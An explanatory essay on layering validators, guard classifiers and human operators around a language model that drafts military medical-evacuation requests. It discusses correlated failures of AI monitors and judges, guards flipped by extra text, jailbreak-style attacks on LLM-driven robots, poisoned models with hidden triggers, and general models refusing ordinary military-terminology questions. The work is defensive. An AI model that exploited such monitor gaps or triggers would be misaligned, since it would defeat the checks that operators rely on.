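Retries are riskier for the evacuation request than for the block plans. The block validator covered everything that made a plan valid, so a plan that passed was a good one, but the evacuation validator covers only a few conditions. If the software tells the model that its patient totals differ, the model can satisfy the rule by changing either number, and it might change the wrong one half the time. The retry would then hide an error that the operator would have seen, because the new output passes the check but is still wrong. The software should keep the original draft and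 show the operator what changed.

Retries also complicate testing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that when blocking an output changes what the model proposes next, scores from recorded outputs may not predict how the whole system behaves. Testers therefore need to run the model and the check together.

### Run-time assurance

Aerospace engineers had a similar problem long before language models. A complex controller might fly an aircraft better than a simple one, but they couldn't prove it was safe. Their solution, run-time assurance, is to let the complex controller fly while simpler software monitors for danger.

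The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. The system switches to the backup when it approaches an unsafe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a predefined maneuver that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

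The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a recoverable state as one from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. It also warns that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The safety guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the backup.

The backup doesn't always have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup's safety with checks while the system runs. In one case study, the neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably avoided collisions.

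If the evacuation model can't produce a valid draft, the operator fills in a blank form from the recording. Three minutes of retries would delay the operator by three minutes, so the team should set a short time limit on them. If the validator crashes, the software should mark drafts as unchecked.

The comparison with aircraft is limited. A flight computer can use physics to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, but there is no equation for working out from nine lines of text whether the casualty is at the grid reference.

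### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his team proposed a similar check for weapons. Their "ethical governor" was a rule-based program between a robot's controller and its weapons. It stored prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the rules of engagement as logical conditions. It blocked an attack if any prohibition applied, if no obligation required the attack, or if the expected harm to civilians was too high. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

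The governor could apply its rules exactly, but it relied on the robot's sensors and other systems for the facts. A rule that protects cemeteries works only if the robot recognizes a cemetery. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption. The evacuation validator has the same weakness on a much smaller scale, because it can compare a grid reference with a map but not with the casualty's real position.

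Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, makes objections that better sensors wouldn't answer:

- The team took the name from the governor that limits a steam engine's speed. Matthias argues that the designers and operators of armed robots have a conflict of interest that was absent with steam engines, and that it makes effective control impossible.
- The design treats ethics as correcting deviations from a reference action, which leaves out conscience and dissent.
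- It confuses laws, just-war rules, rules of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties.
- Engineers who build such systems may end up regulating conduct in war without public scrutiny or democratic control.

Arkin's design partly addressed the conflict of interest by requiring two-key permission for changes to the stored laws of war. This would make it harder for one person to loosen the rules, but it wouldn't stop an organization that wanted them loosened. The objection about scrutiny also applies to simpler systems such as the evacuation validator, because whoever defines its operating area decides which casualties' requests need an extra check.

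It is unclear whether the governor influenced any real weapon. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a method for assessing whether a weapon system is legally and ethically ready for use.

### Rule checks on plans from language models

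Recent tests on robots show that rule checks can be very effective but depend heavily on the rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model uses the robot's current map to turn general rules, such as not harming anyone, into specific conditions. The model never sees the user's instructions. Ordinary code then checks the robot's plan against those conditions. In tests with hostile instructions, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to under 3%, and it still completed all the safe tasks.

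The researchers proved that their code always returns a plan that meets the written conditions. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong conditions, for example when the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The method also requires an accurate map.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter system on 207 tasks, including airline bookings, retail orders and work with files. A language model and human reviewers turned each set of policies into 24 to 41 logical formulas, which took a few hours per set. For each task, a model writes a plan, an automated prover checks the plan against the formulas, and a monitor checks each action again before it happens. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 50 airline tasks.

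| Check | Rule violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 52% |
| Another language model as judge | 11 | 54% |
| AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor | 7 | 56% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts, another rule-based monitor | 8 | 50% |
| Soteria | 0 | 88% |

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested, largely because of the monitor. In tests of two smaller models without the monitor, 12 and 22 violations remained, even though the prover had checked the plans. The plans helped the models finish their tasks, because when the monitor blocked an action, the model could look up what to do instead.

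On the file tasks, Opus had no violations under Soteria but completed only 18.6% of the tasks. Without any check it completed 30.2%, though more than half of those runs broke a rule. The zero-violation result depends on the formulas being right, and the researchers had to correct some wrong formulas and add missing ones while they reviewed the results.

A monitor's measured performance can depend heavily on the test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and eliminated hazardous actions by robots. In the Soteria tests, violations still occurred with every model when AgentSpec was used. The survey also warns against relying on a model to criticize its own plans, because a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it.

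### What rules can and cannot cover

A validator's behavior follows from its code, so a reviewer can read the rule on patient totals and prove that no draft with mismatched totals will pass. The reviewer doesn't need a test sample or a confidence level for this. But the proof covers only whether the totals match, so a draft can still pass when both totals are wrong.

Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments. Code can enforce a daily spending limit exactly because it only has to add numbers. A ban on sending personal information to strangers is different, because something has to recognize personal information in free text, and it will sometimes be wrong. The evacuation system has similar differences:

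| Condition | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The patient totals in lines 3 and 5 agree | Code can enforce it |
| No second request from the same call sign within ten minutes, unless the operator confirms it | Code can enforce it if it keeps a record of earlier requests |
| The coordination center eventually acknowledges every request | No check before sending can enforce it, but a timer can alert the operator |
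| Line 6 fits the speaker's account of the enemy | It takes judgment, from a person or a trained model |

A guard classifier could help with the last condition, because nobody has to write a rule for every way a medic might describe enemy troops. But it adds a second model whose behavior is hard to predict. Nobody can derive its error rate from its code, and Kezins and colleagues' analysis of three toxicity classifiers showed that good test scores don't rule out gaps.

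### How guard classifiers work

Most guards are language models that developers fine-tune on examples labeled safe or unsafe. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, describe Llama Guard as a family of Llama models tuned to classify both users' requests and models' responses. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists other guards based on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models and trained on data such as malicious instructions. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a smaller guard with 0.3 billion weights, compared with 7 to 27 billion for the other guards in its tests. This guard makes several predictions, such as the category of harm, and fixed rules combine them into a verdict.

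A guard usually produces a score, and the software flags any text whose score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues compared two ways to set the threshold. One maximizes Youden's J, the share of bad texts caught minus the share of good texts flagged. The other, more cautious way uses the lowest score of any bad text in the evaluation set, so that the guard catches all the bad texts in that set. For their smallest model, the cautious threshold raised the estimated coverage of harmful text from 55% to 100%. A lower threshold usually also causes more false alarms.

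Existing guards mostly look for harmful content, and a wrong evacuation request usually contains none. For example, an N in line 6 is dangerous only because the speaker described enemy fire. A team would have to train its own guard on pairs of transcripts and drafts, including drafts with deliberately altered lines. No one appears to have published results for such a guard, so the figures for harmful content only indicate how guards behave in general.

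A military customer may not control every guard in its system. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates its own classifiers. An update could change which casualty reports the classifiers let through, so a unit that uses such a service should regularly test it with a fixed set of ordinary reports.

### Accuracy, false alarms and unfamiliar inputs

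The best recent guards produce few false alarms on tests similar to their intended use. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compared a calibrated guard with an uncalibrated one. With calibration, false alarms on 238 harmless items fell from 85 (35.7%) to 1 (0.4%), and the share of violations missed fell from about 15% to 2%. With so few harmless items, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%.

Alarming words in harmless text often cause false alarms. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a guard on XSTest, which includes questions like how not to "bomb" a school test. The guard wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. Casualty reports are full of alarming words. Johns and colleagues found that some general models refused even questions about weapons control status, a standard military term. Their test didn't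 cover separate guards, but a guard trained on civilian examples would probably make similar mistakes.

Some guards catch little harmful content when held to a low false-alarm rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Nearly all its scores were 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. The scores of a simpler guard that gave only a label matched its real accuracy much better.

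Extra text in the input can also change a guard's verdict. Researchers tested five guards on more than 6,000 harmful requests, with and without harmless passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% on responses. Most of the changes made a correct verdict wrong, and a single passage caused much of the effect.

An evacuation guard should therefore receive only what it needs: the transcript, the draft and the list of codes. Adding or removing a document later means testing the guard again.

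A guard may not follow the written rules it is given. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted the rule that an unsafe text had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". A general model with 4 billion weights changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard, did so in only 36%. If a unit changes its written policy, its guard may still enforce the old one.

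### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the evacuation model produces 10,000 drafts and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A guard catches 90% of the wrong drafts and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct drafts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The guard does useful work here. Only 0.2% of the drafts it doesn't flag are wrong, compared with 2% before. But 73% of its flags are false, because there are 49 correct drafts for every wrong one. If $\pi$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that the guard catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

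$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%$$

This share, called precision, depends heavily on how often the model makes mistakes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8.3% if only 0.1% are. The same thing happens to the evacuation guard as the main model improves:

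| Share of drafts that are wrong | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

At two minutes per flag, the 490 false alarms take more than 16 hours of operators' time, and each one delays a correct request. They may also make operators less careful. Any five flags in a row have about a one-in-five chance of all being false, and an operator who has just dismissed five may only glance at the sixth. If operators wrongly dismiss 30% of the real flags, 54 more errors get through, raising the total from 20 to 74. The 30% is an assumption, so a team should measure the actual rate by adding known errors to realistic exercises.

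A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose it catches 75% of wrong drafts and flags 1% of correct ones. Operators then get 248 flags, of which 150 are real errors, and another 50 errors get through. Compared with the lower threshold, this avoids 392 false alarms but misses 30 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does less harm than about 13 false alarms. The lower threshold is probably better for wrong grid references, while the higher one may be better for wrong smoke codes.

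Choosing by Youden's J would mean using the lower threshold in both cases, because J is 0.85 there and 0.74 at the higher one. But J gives equal weight to a percentage point of errors caught, which is 2 drafts here, and a percentage point of false alarms, which is 98.

A team can also raise precision by using the guard only where mistakes are common or serious, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends. Suppose 2,000 of the messages describe enemy activity indirectly, and these account for 120 of the 200 errors. If the guard checked only these messages, it would flag 108 real errors and raise 94 false alarms, a precision of 53%. But 92 errors would go undetected, including 80 in messages the guard never checked.

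A flag that identifies the line and the conflicting evidence, such as "Line 6 is N, but the speaker mentioned fire from the treeline", lets the operator check one line in a few seconds, while a general warning makes them reread the whole draft. Ordinary code can copy the relevant words from the evidence field into the flag, so the guard doesn't have to write an explanation that might be wrong.

Operators' decisions on flagged drafts reveal the guard's false alarms but not the errors it misses. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample of outputs, because otherwise nobody will notice if the model gets worse. But in the example, a 1% sample of the unflagged drafts would be only 93 drafts, with less than a one-in-five chance of containing any error. Reviewers would have to check about 2,300 drafts on average to find five missed errors.

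## Combining the methods, and when to build a single-purpose system instead

Every narrowing method, even a good guard classifier, lets some wrong drafts through. A working system therefore combines several methods, but combining them is worthwhile only if they miss different errors.

### The evacuation system from start to finish

When Dagger Two's report arrives, software saves the recording and transcribes it. Ordinary code finds the eight-digit sequence and the phrase "two casualties". A language model receives the transcript and the list of codes in a new conversation, works through the report in free text, then fills in the form under a mask. It writes "not stated" for facts the report leaves out. A validator checks the draft against the map, the list of call signs and the number of casualties, and a guard classifier compares line 6 with the speaker's words. The operator reads the grid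 reference back over the radio, asks for the missing facts and sends the request.

The system doesn't need retrieval, because the list of codes fits in the prompt. Distillation is useful only if the model has to run on a small field device.

| Layer | Failures it handles | A failure that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio check | Recordings outside the tested range | A clear recording with one misheard digit |
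| Fine-tuning with refusals and incomplete reports | Most out-of-scope messages and invented values | A phrase unlike any in the training data |
| Schema and mask | Malformed drafts; grid references that are not in the transcript | A permitted code that is wrong |
| Validator | Sites outside the operating area; unknown call signs; wrong patient totals | Two swapped digits that keep the site inside the area |
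| Guard classifier | N in line 6 after a report of enemy fire | A phrase that the main model and the guard both misinterpret |
| Operator | Misheard grid references; missing facts | A wrong code after 200 correct drafts |
| Acknowledgment timer | Requests that never reach the coordination center | A request that arrives with the wrong contents |

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports that commercial developers have settled on a similar stack and that the evidence for its safety comes mainly from testing. The mask and the validator are partial exceptions, because a reviewer can prove what they block.

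Some failures get past every layer:

- The medic misreads the map, then confirms the wrong grid reference when the operator reads it back.
- The medic doesn't know about a third casualty.
- Enemy troops return after the call.
- Someone with a captured radio and a current call sign reports casualties who don't exist.

In all four cases the draft accurately reflects a false or outdated report. Finding the error takes information from outside the message, such as a password challenge or a second call as the helicopter approaches.

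### The arithmetic of layers

The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain defense in depth, the practice of stacking protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. Let $m_1$ be the share of wrong drafts that one check misses, and $m_{2|1}$ the share of those misses that another check also misses. The share that gets past both is

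$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong drafts. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the wrong drafts that got past the first, so 1% get past both. If the second catches only a fifth of those the first missed, 8% get past both. Of the 200 wrong drafts in the earlier guard example, 2 would go undetected in the first case and 16 in the second.

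Testing each check separately can't distinguish these cases, because each check catches 180 of the 200 errors in both. The second check may also add a similar number of false alarms either way, up to 490 if it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct drafts. If the two checks miss mostly the same errors, the operators would deal with those alarms to catch four more wrong drafts.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap for checks on AI agents. The test had 1,119 actions, including 560 that the checks should have blocked, such as deleting a production database. Yang compared 174 pattern-matching rules with several language models acting as judges.

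| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One of the Claude models missed 59 bad actions. The rules caught 52 of these, while the other Claude model caught only 30, even though it was more accurate than the rules when each was used alone. Pairing models from different companies gave no clear advantage.

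This is a good reason to combine a validator with a guard instead of using two guards, but the rules worked well only on familiar material. They missed about 6% of bad actions in the two collections their developers had used to improve them, and 53% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other infrastructure. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but didn't improve the combined system, because the new rules caught only bad actions that the models already caught. An evacuation team should therefore write new validator rules for errors that get past the whole system.

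GPT-5.5 handed 47 of the 560 bad actions to a human for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those hand-overs count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. For the evacuation system, a hand-over should count as a catch only if an operator is free to deal with it.

A team can measure how often all its checks miss the same error by running each check on the same set of wrong drafts and counting the drafts that none of them catches. At a 2% error rate, the team needs about 10,000 drafts to collect 200 wrong ones. Planting errors is faster, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

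### Why models make the same mistakes

Other studies have found overlap like that between Yang's models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

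Shared training data is a likely cause, though not the only possible one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text, went through similar training on human feedback and have similar designs. Using a different kind of model may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized judging models repeated many of the language models' errors.

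Some cases are also hard for both people and models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each independently write a version of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and got 48 usable programs. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many programs had the same geometric mistake, and a few failed because of an ambiguity in the specification.

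Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which any two better programs could outvote. In a broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed.

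For the evacuation request, if two models take "quiet since" to mean there are no enemy troops, a third will probably agree. A clearer specification would help more than another vote. For example, the medical command could decide that any enemy fire in the previous two hours makes line 6 at least P.

The main model shouldn't check its own draft in the same conversation. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The guard also shouldn't see the main model's reasoning. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes a setting where elaborately written wrong answers raised the rate of confident errors by AI judges from 1.5% to 7.9%.

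Checks can also fail together because they share an input. If the speech-recognition software drops "not" from "the site is not secure", the model, the guard and an operator who reads only the transcript will all miss the error. A second transcription program or an operator who listens to the recording might catch it.

### What to test again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that the team tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model version, prompt or document collection can change a system's behavior even when its code stays the same.

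| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Base model, its fine-tuning or its numerical precision | All five measures, behavioral drift, confidence thresholds, and the errors that all checks miss |
| Prompt | All five measures, especially refusals and "not stated" |
| Documents or list of codes | Accuracy on the affected lines, abstention and the guard; for a retrieval system, also search, citations and each level of access |
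| Schema | Every combination of codes in the receiving software, then accuracy, since field names and order can change the answers |
| Validator rules | Each rule at its limits, then false alarms on stored drafts; if the software allows retries, the model and validator together |

Changing two parts at once makes it hard to find the cause of a new error. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls changing the model and prompt together the riskiest case, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together.

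*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes:

$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the type of outcome for message $x$, such as a draft or a hand-over. The measure doesn't count a change from P to N inside a draft, so the team should also compare the drafts line by line. Suppose a new model changes line 6 for 60 of 3,000 messages, correcting 30 errors and introducing 30 others. Its accuracy is unchanged, but if most of the new errors wrongly give N, the system has become more dangerous. Running the old model twice shows how many differences occur without any update.

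*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of messages and a fresh one. Reusing the permanent set takes little work because the medics have already written its answer key. The fresh set shows whether the developers have adapted the system to the old messages.

All of this assumes that the team knows when something has changed. Vendors of hosted models can update the weights, the safety rules or the servers without changing the model's name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It also cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. The code may not have become that much worse, since extra formatting marks alone can stop it from running, but software that depended on it would still have failed.

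Yang had the same problem during the tests of agent checks. In 50 of 112 batches, some requests for Claude Opus 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in each response that recorded the model's version. The evacuation software should log this field and stop using the model if the version changes unexpectedly. The log won't show every change to the servers or safety filters, so the software should also run a small set of test messages every day.

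A newer version can also be worse for a particular job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of Yang's 560 bad actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged only 4. A team that replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 as a guard would get far fewer false alarms but miss more than four times as many bad actions.

Chishti and colleagues recommend that users write down the behavior they require, test each kind of risk separately and block any model update that fails. Their trial used only 25 prompts, but the procedure is sound, provided the user can delay the update. A unit that runs an open model on its own hardware can keep the weights unchanged indefinitely, but a unit that uses a hosted model depends on the vendor to keep the old version available.

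Pentagon policy leaves little time for testing. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that security authorization usually takes three to six months or longer. The Army also requires a separate assessment before software approved for its office network can run on field devices. A new board can waive some requirements, but a waiver doesn't show how the new model handles casualty reports.

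A sensible compromise is to let staff try the new model in the general assistant immediately, but keep the tested version for evacuation requests until the new one passes its tests. The same policy calls for modular systems with replaceable parts, which should make this easier.

### The argument for insulating military systems

Careful retesting may still miss a problem that someone planted during pre-training. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that this is one of several reasons to separate military systems from commercial foundation models, their term for general-purpose models. They are mainly concerned with intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

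1. Commercial models learn from enormous collections of internet data, which contain personal information and which outsiders can poison by planting harmful examples.
2. Nobody can trace all the data and human labor that went into such a model, although military and safety-critical systems require traceability.
3. Fine-tuning and guardrails don't remove these weaknesses, and attackers can get around them.
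4. Adversaries can extract training data from a model's outputs, even without its weights, and use personal information to find and track people.
5. The models may therefore be impossible to secure well enough for military use, so it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from them.

The experiments on hidden triggers and pruning give the third premise a lot of support, because further training left unwanted behavior or skills in place. The fourth premise is partly about a different problem, because an adversary could still use a commercial model to track people even if every army built its own models. Protecting civilians' data therefore also requires limits on what commercial developers collect.

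Khlaaf has since objected more broadly to generative AI in targeting, saying it is often only about 50% accurate. A single figure like this isn't enough to determine whether a model is suitable for a particular job.

### *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*

The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, published Airwars' related interactive story, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, on July 28, 2026. It follows a fictional attack through six stages, from data collection to assessment after the strike. Its creators say advanced militaries already use the types of AI it depicts.

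In the story, software detects unusual truck traffic at a disused community center and tracks every phone that enters the area. One phone sends a text message, and a language model's translation of it includes the words "launching soon". The phone belongs to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another system scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, just high enough to classify him as a member. An analyst, who has three minutes to review the evidence and can't check the translation, confirms the classification.

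The systems form a chain, each passing its result to the next. This differs from layered checks, where each check can stop the same mistake. If five stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). A later stage may correct an earlier error, but in the story the uncertain translation triggers an emergency procedure that leaves less time for checking.

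The story is an illustration and doesn't include error rates, so it can't show how often real systems fail in this way. It also provides only limited support for replacing general-purpose models with specialized ones. Language models handle the translation and social media posts, but the story shows older, narrower kinds of AI making mistakes too. These include decision trees for risk scores, random forests for social connections and image-recognition networks for satellite pictures.

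The evacuation system also has a short chain, in which speech recognition feeds a language model that drafts the form. Keeping the recording and the speaker's exact words next to the draft lets the operator check the speech recognition.

### Which premises the replies meet

One reply is that purpose-built models would lack training data and language ability. The SALUTE team's filtered military corpus had only about 107 million tokens, far too few to train a model that understands language as well as current general models do. Armed forces have more text than that, but much of it is classified or hard to combine. Courtney describes how different labels and formats can prevent one service from retraining another's model. This is a serious practical objection to building a military replacement for a general assistant, but it doesn't refute any of the security premises. It also hardly applies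 to a form or a simple parser, which needs no training data.

A small classifier can still be influenced by internet text or a commercial model, because developers usually start with a model already trained on that text or have a commercial model label the examples. To avoid both, a unit would have to train the classifier from random weights on reports it had labeled itself, and it would probably need many more of them.

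Another reply is that older single-purpose systems also failed. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Gospel and Lavender, Israeli targeting systems that they link to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza, were not foundation models. They also acknowledge that models built only for the military would still be inaccurate and could still leak data. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of the Pentagon's Project Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, though this doesn't prove that the software was responsible. These cases show that insulation isn't enough to make a targeting system safe, but not that a military can safely ignore poisoning or missing records of where the training data came from.

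For a bounded task, the most useful reply is that layers can limit the output whatever the weights contain. If line 6 accepts only six values, the model can't use it to reveal someone's address. The line 6 schema shown earlier still has a gap because its evidence field accepts free text, but requiring that field to match a passage in the transcript word for word would close it. The software would also have to hide the model's free-text reasoning from anyone without permission to see it.

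This largely addresses the premise about data extraction, at least for people who can see only the finished form. It only partly addresses the premise about poisoning, because a poisoned model could still write N, a permitted value, whenever a certain phrase appears. A guard might catch the error, but one built from a model trained on the same poisoned data might have the same trigger. The layers also don't make the training data traceable.

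Limiting a system's outputs does not always make it safe. A targeting system that can answer only "attack" or "don't attack" has fewer possible outputs than one that drafts evacuation requests, but an "attack" answer can kill people, while a careful operator can usually correct a wrong draft. The argument for insulation is therefore much stronger for targeting than for evacuation requests.

### Choosing the simplest system that works

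No published study appears to have compared a form, a parser, a classifier and a general-purpose model on the same military task. The choice depends mainly on who has the facts and how that person reports them.

| System | When it suffices | Evacuation example |
|---|---|---|
| Form with buttons | The person who knows the facts has a device and time to use it | A planned transfer between medical facilities |
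| Rule-based parser | People use fixed words in a fixed order | A report spoken line by line, such as "Line six, papa" |
| Trained classifier | Wording varies, but the answers come from a short list and the unit has plenty of labeled examples | Choosing the line 6 code from free speech |
| General-purpose model | Wording varies widely and several facts affect one answer, or labeled examples are scarce | A frightened soldier's account in no particular order |

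A form can also flag missing facts while the medic is still there to supply them. The nine-line format is meant to make radio reports regular, so a parser may be able to handle many of them. A unit should find out how many a parser can handle before it buys a model.

The options also work together. Suppose a strict parser handles 7,000 of 10,000 messages and passes the other 3,000 to a language model. Those 3,000 are probably harder, so the model might get 4% of them wrong, compared with 2% if it handled all 10,000. That would produce 120 wrong drafts instead of 200, provided the parser's own errors are negligible. Most messages would also be unaffected when the vendor updates the model.

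A general-purpose model is justified if it makes fewer dangerous errors than the simpler options on the same realistic messages, or if it makes slightly more but saves enough time to outweigh them. The unit also needs a way to catch the remaining errors before they cause harm, and enough control over updates to test each new version. If the unit can't get that control from a vendor, it should run a fixed model on its own hardware, or use the parser and let operators fill in the remaining forms by hand.
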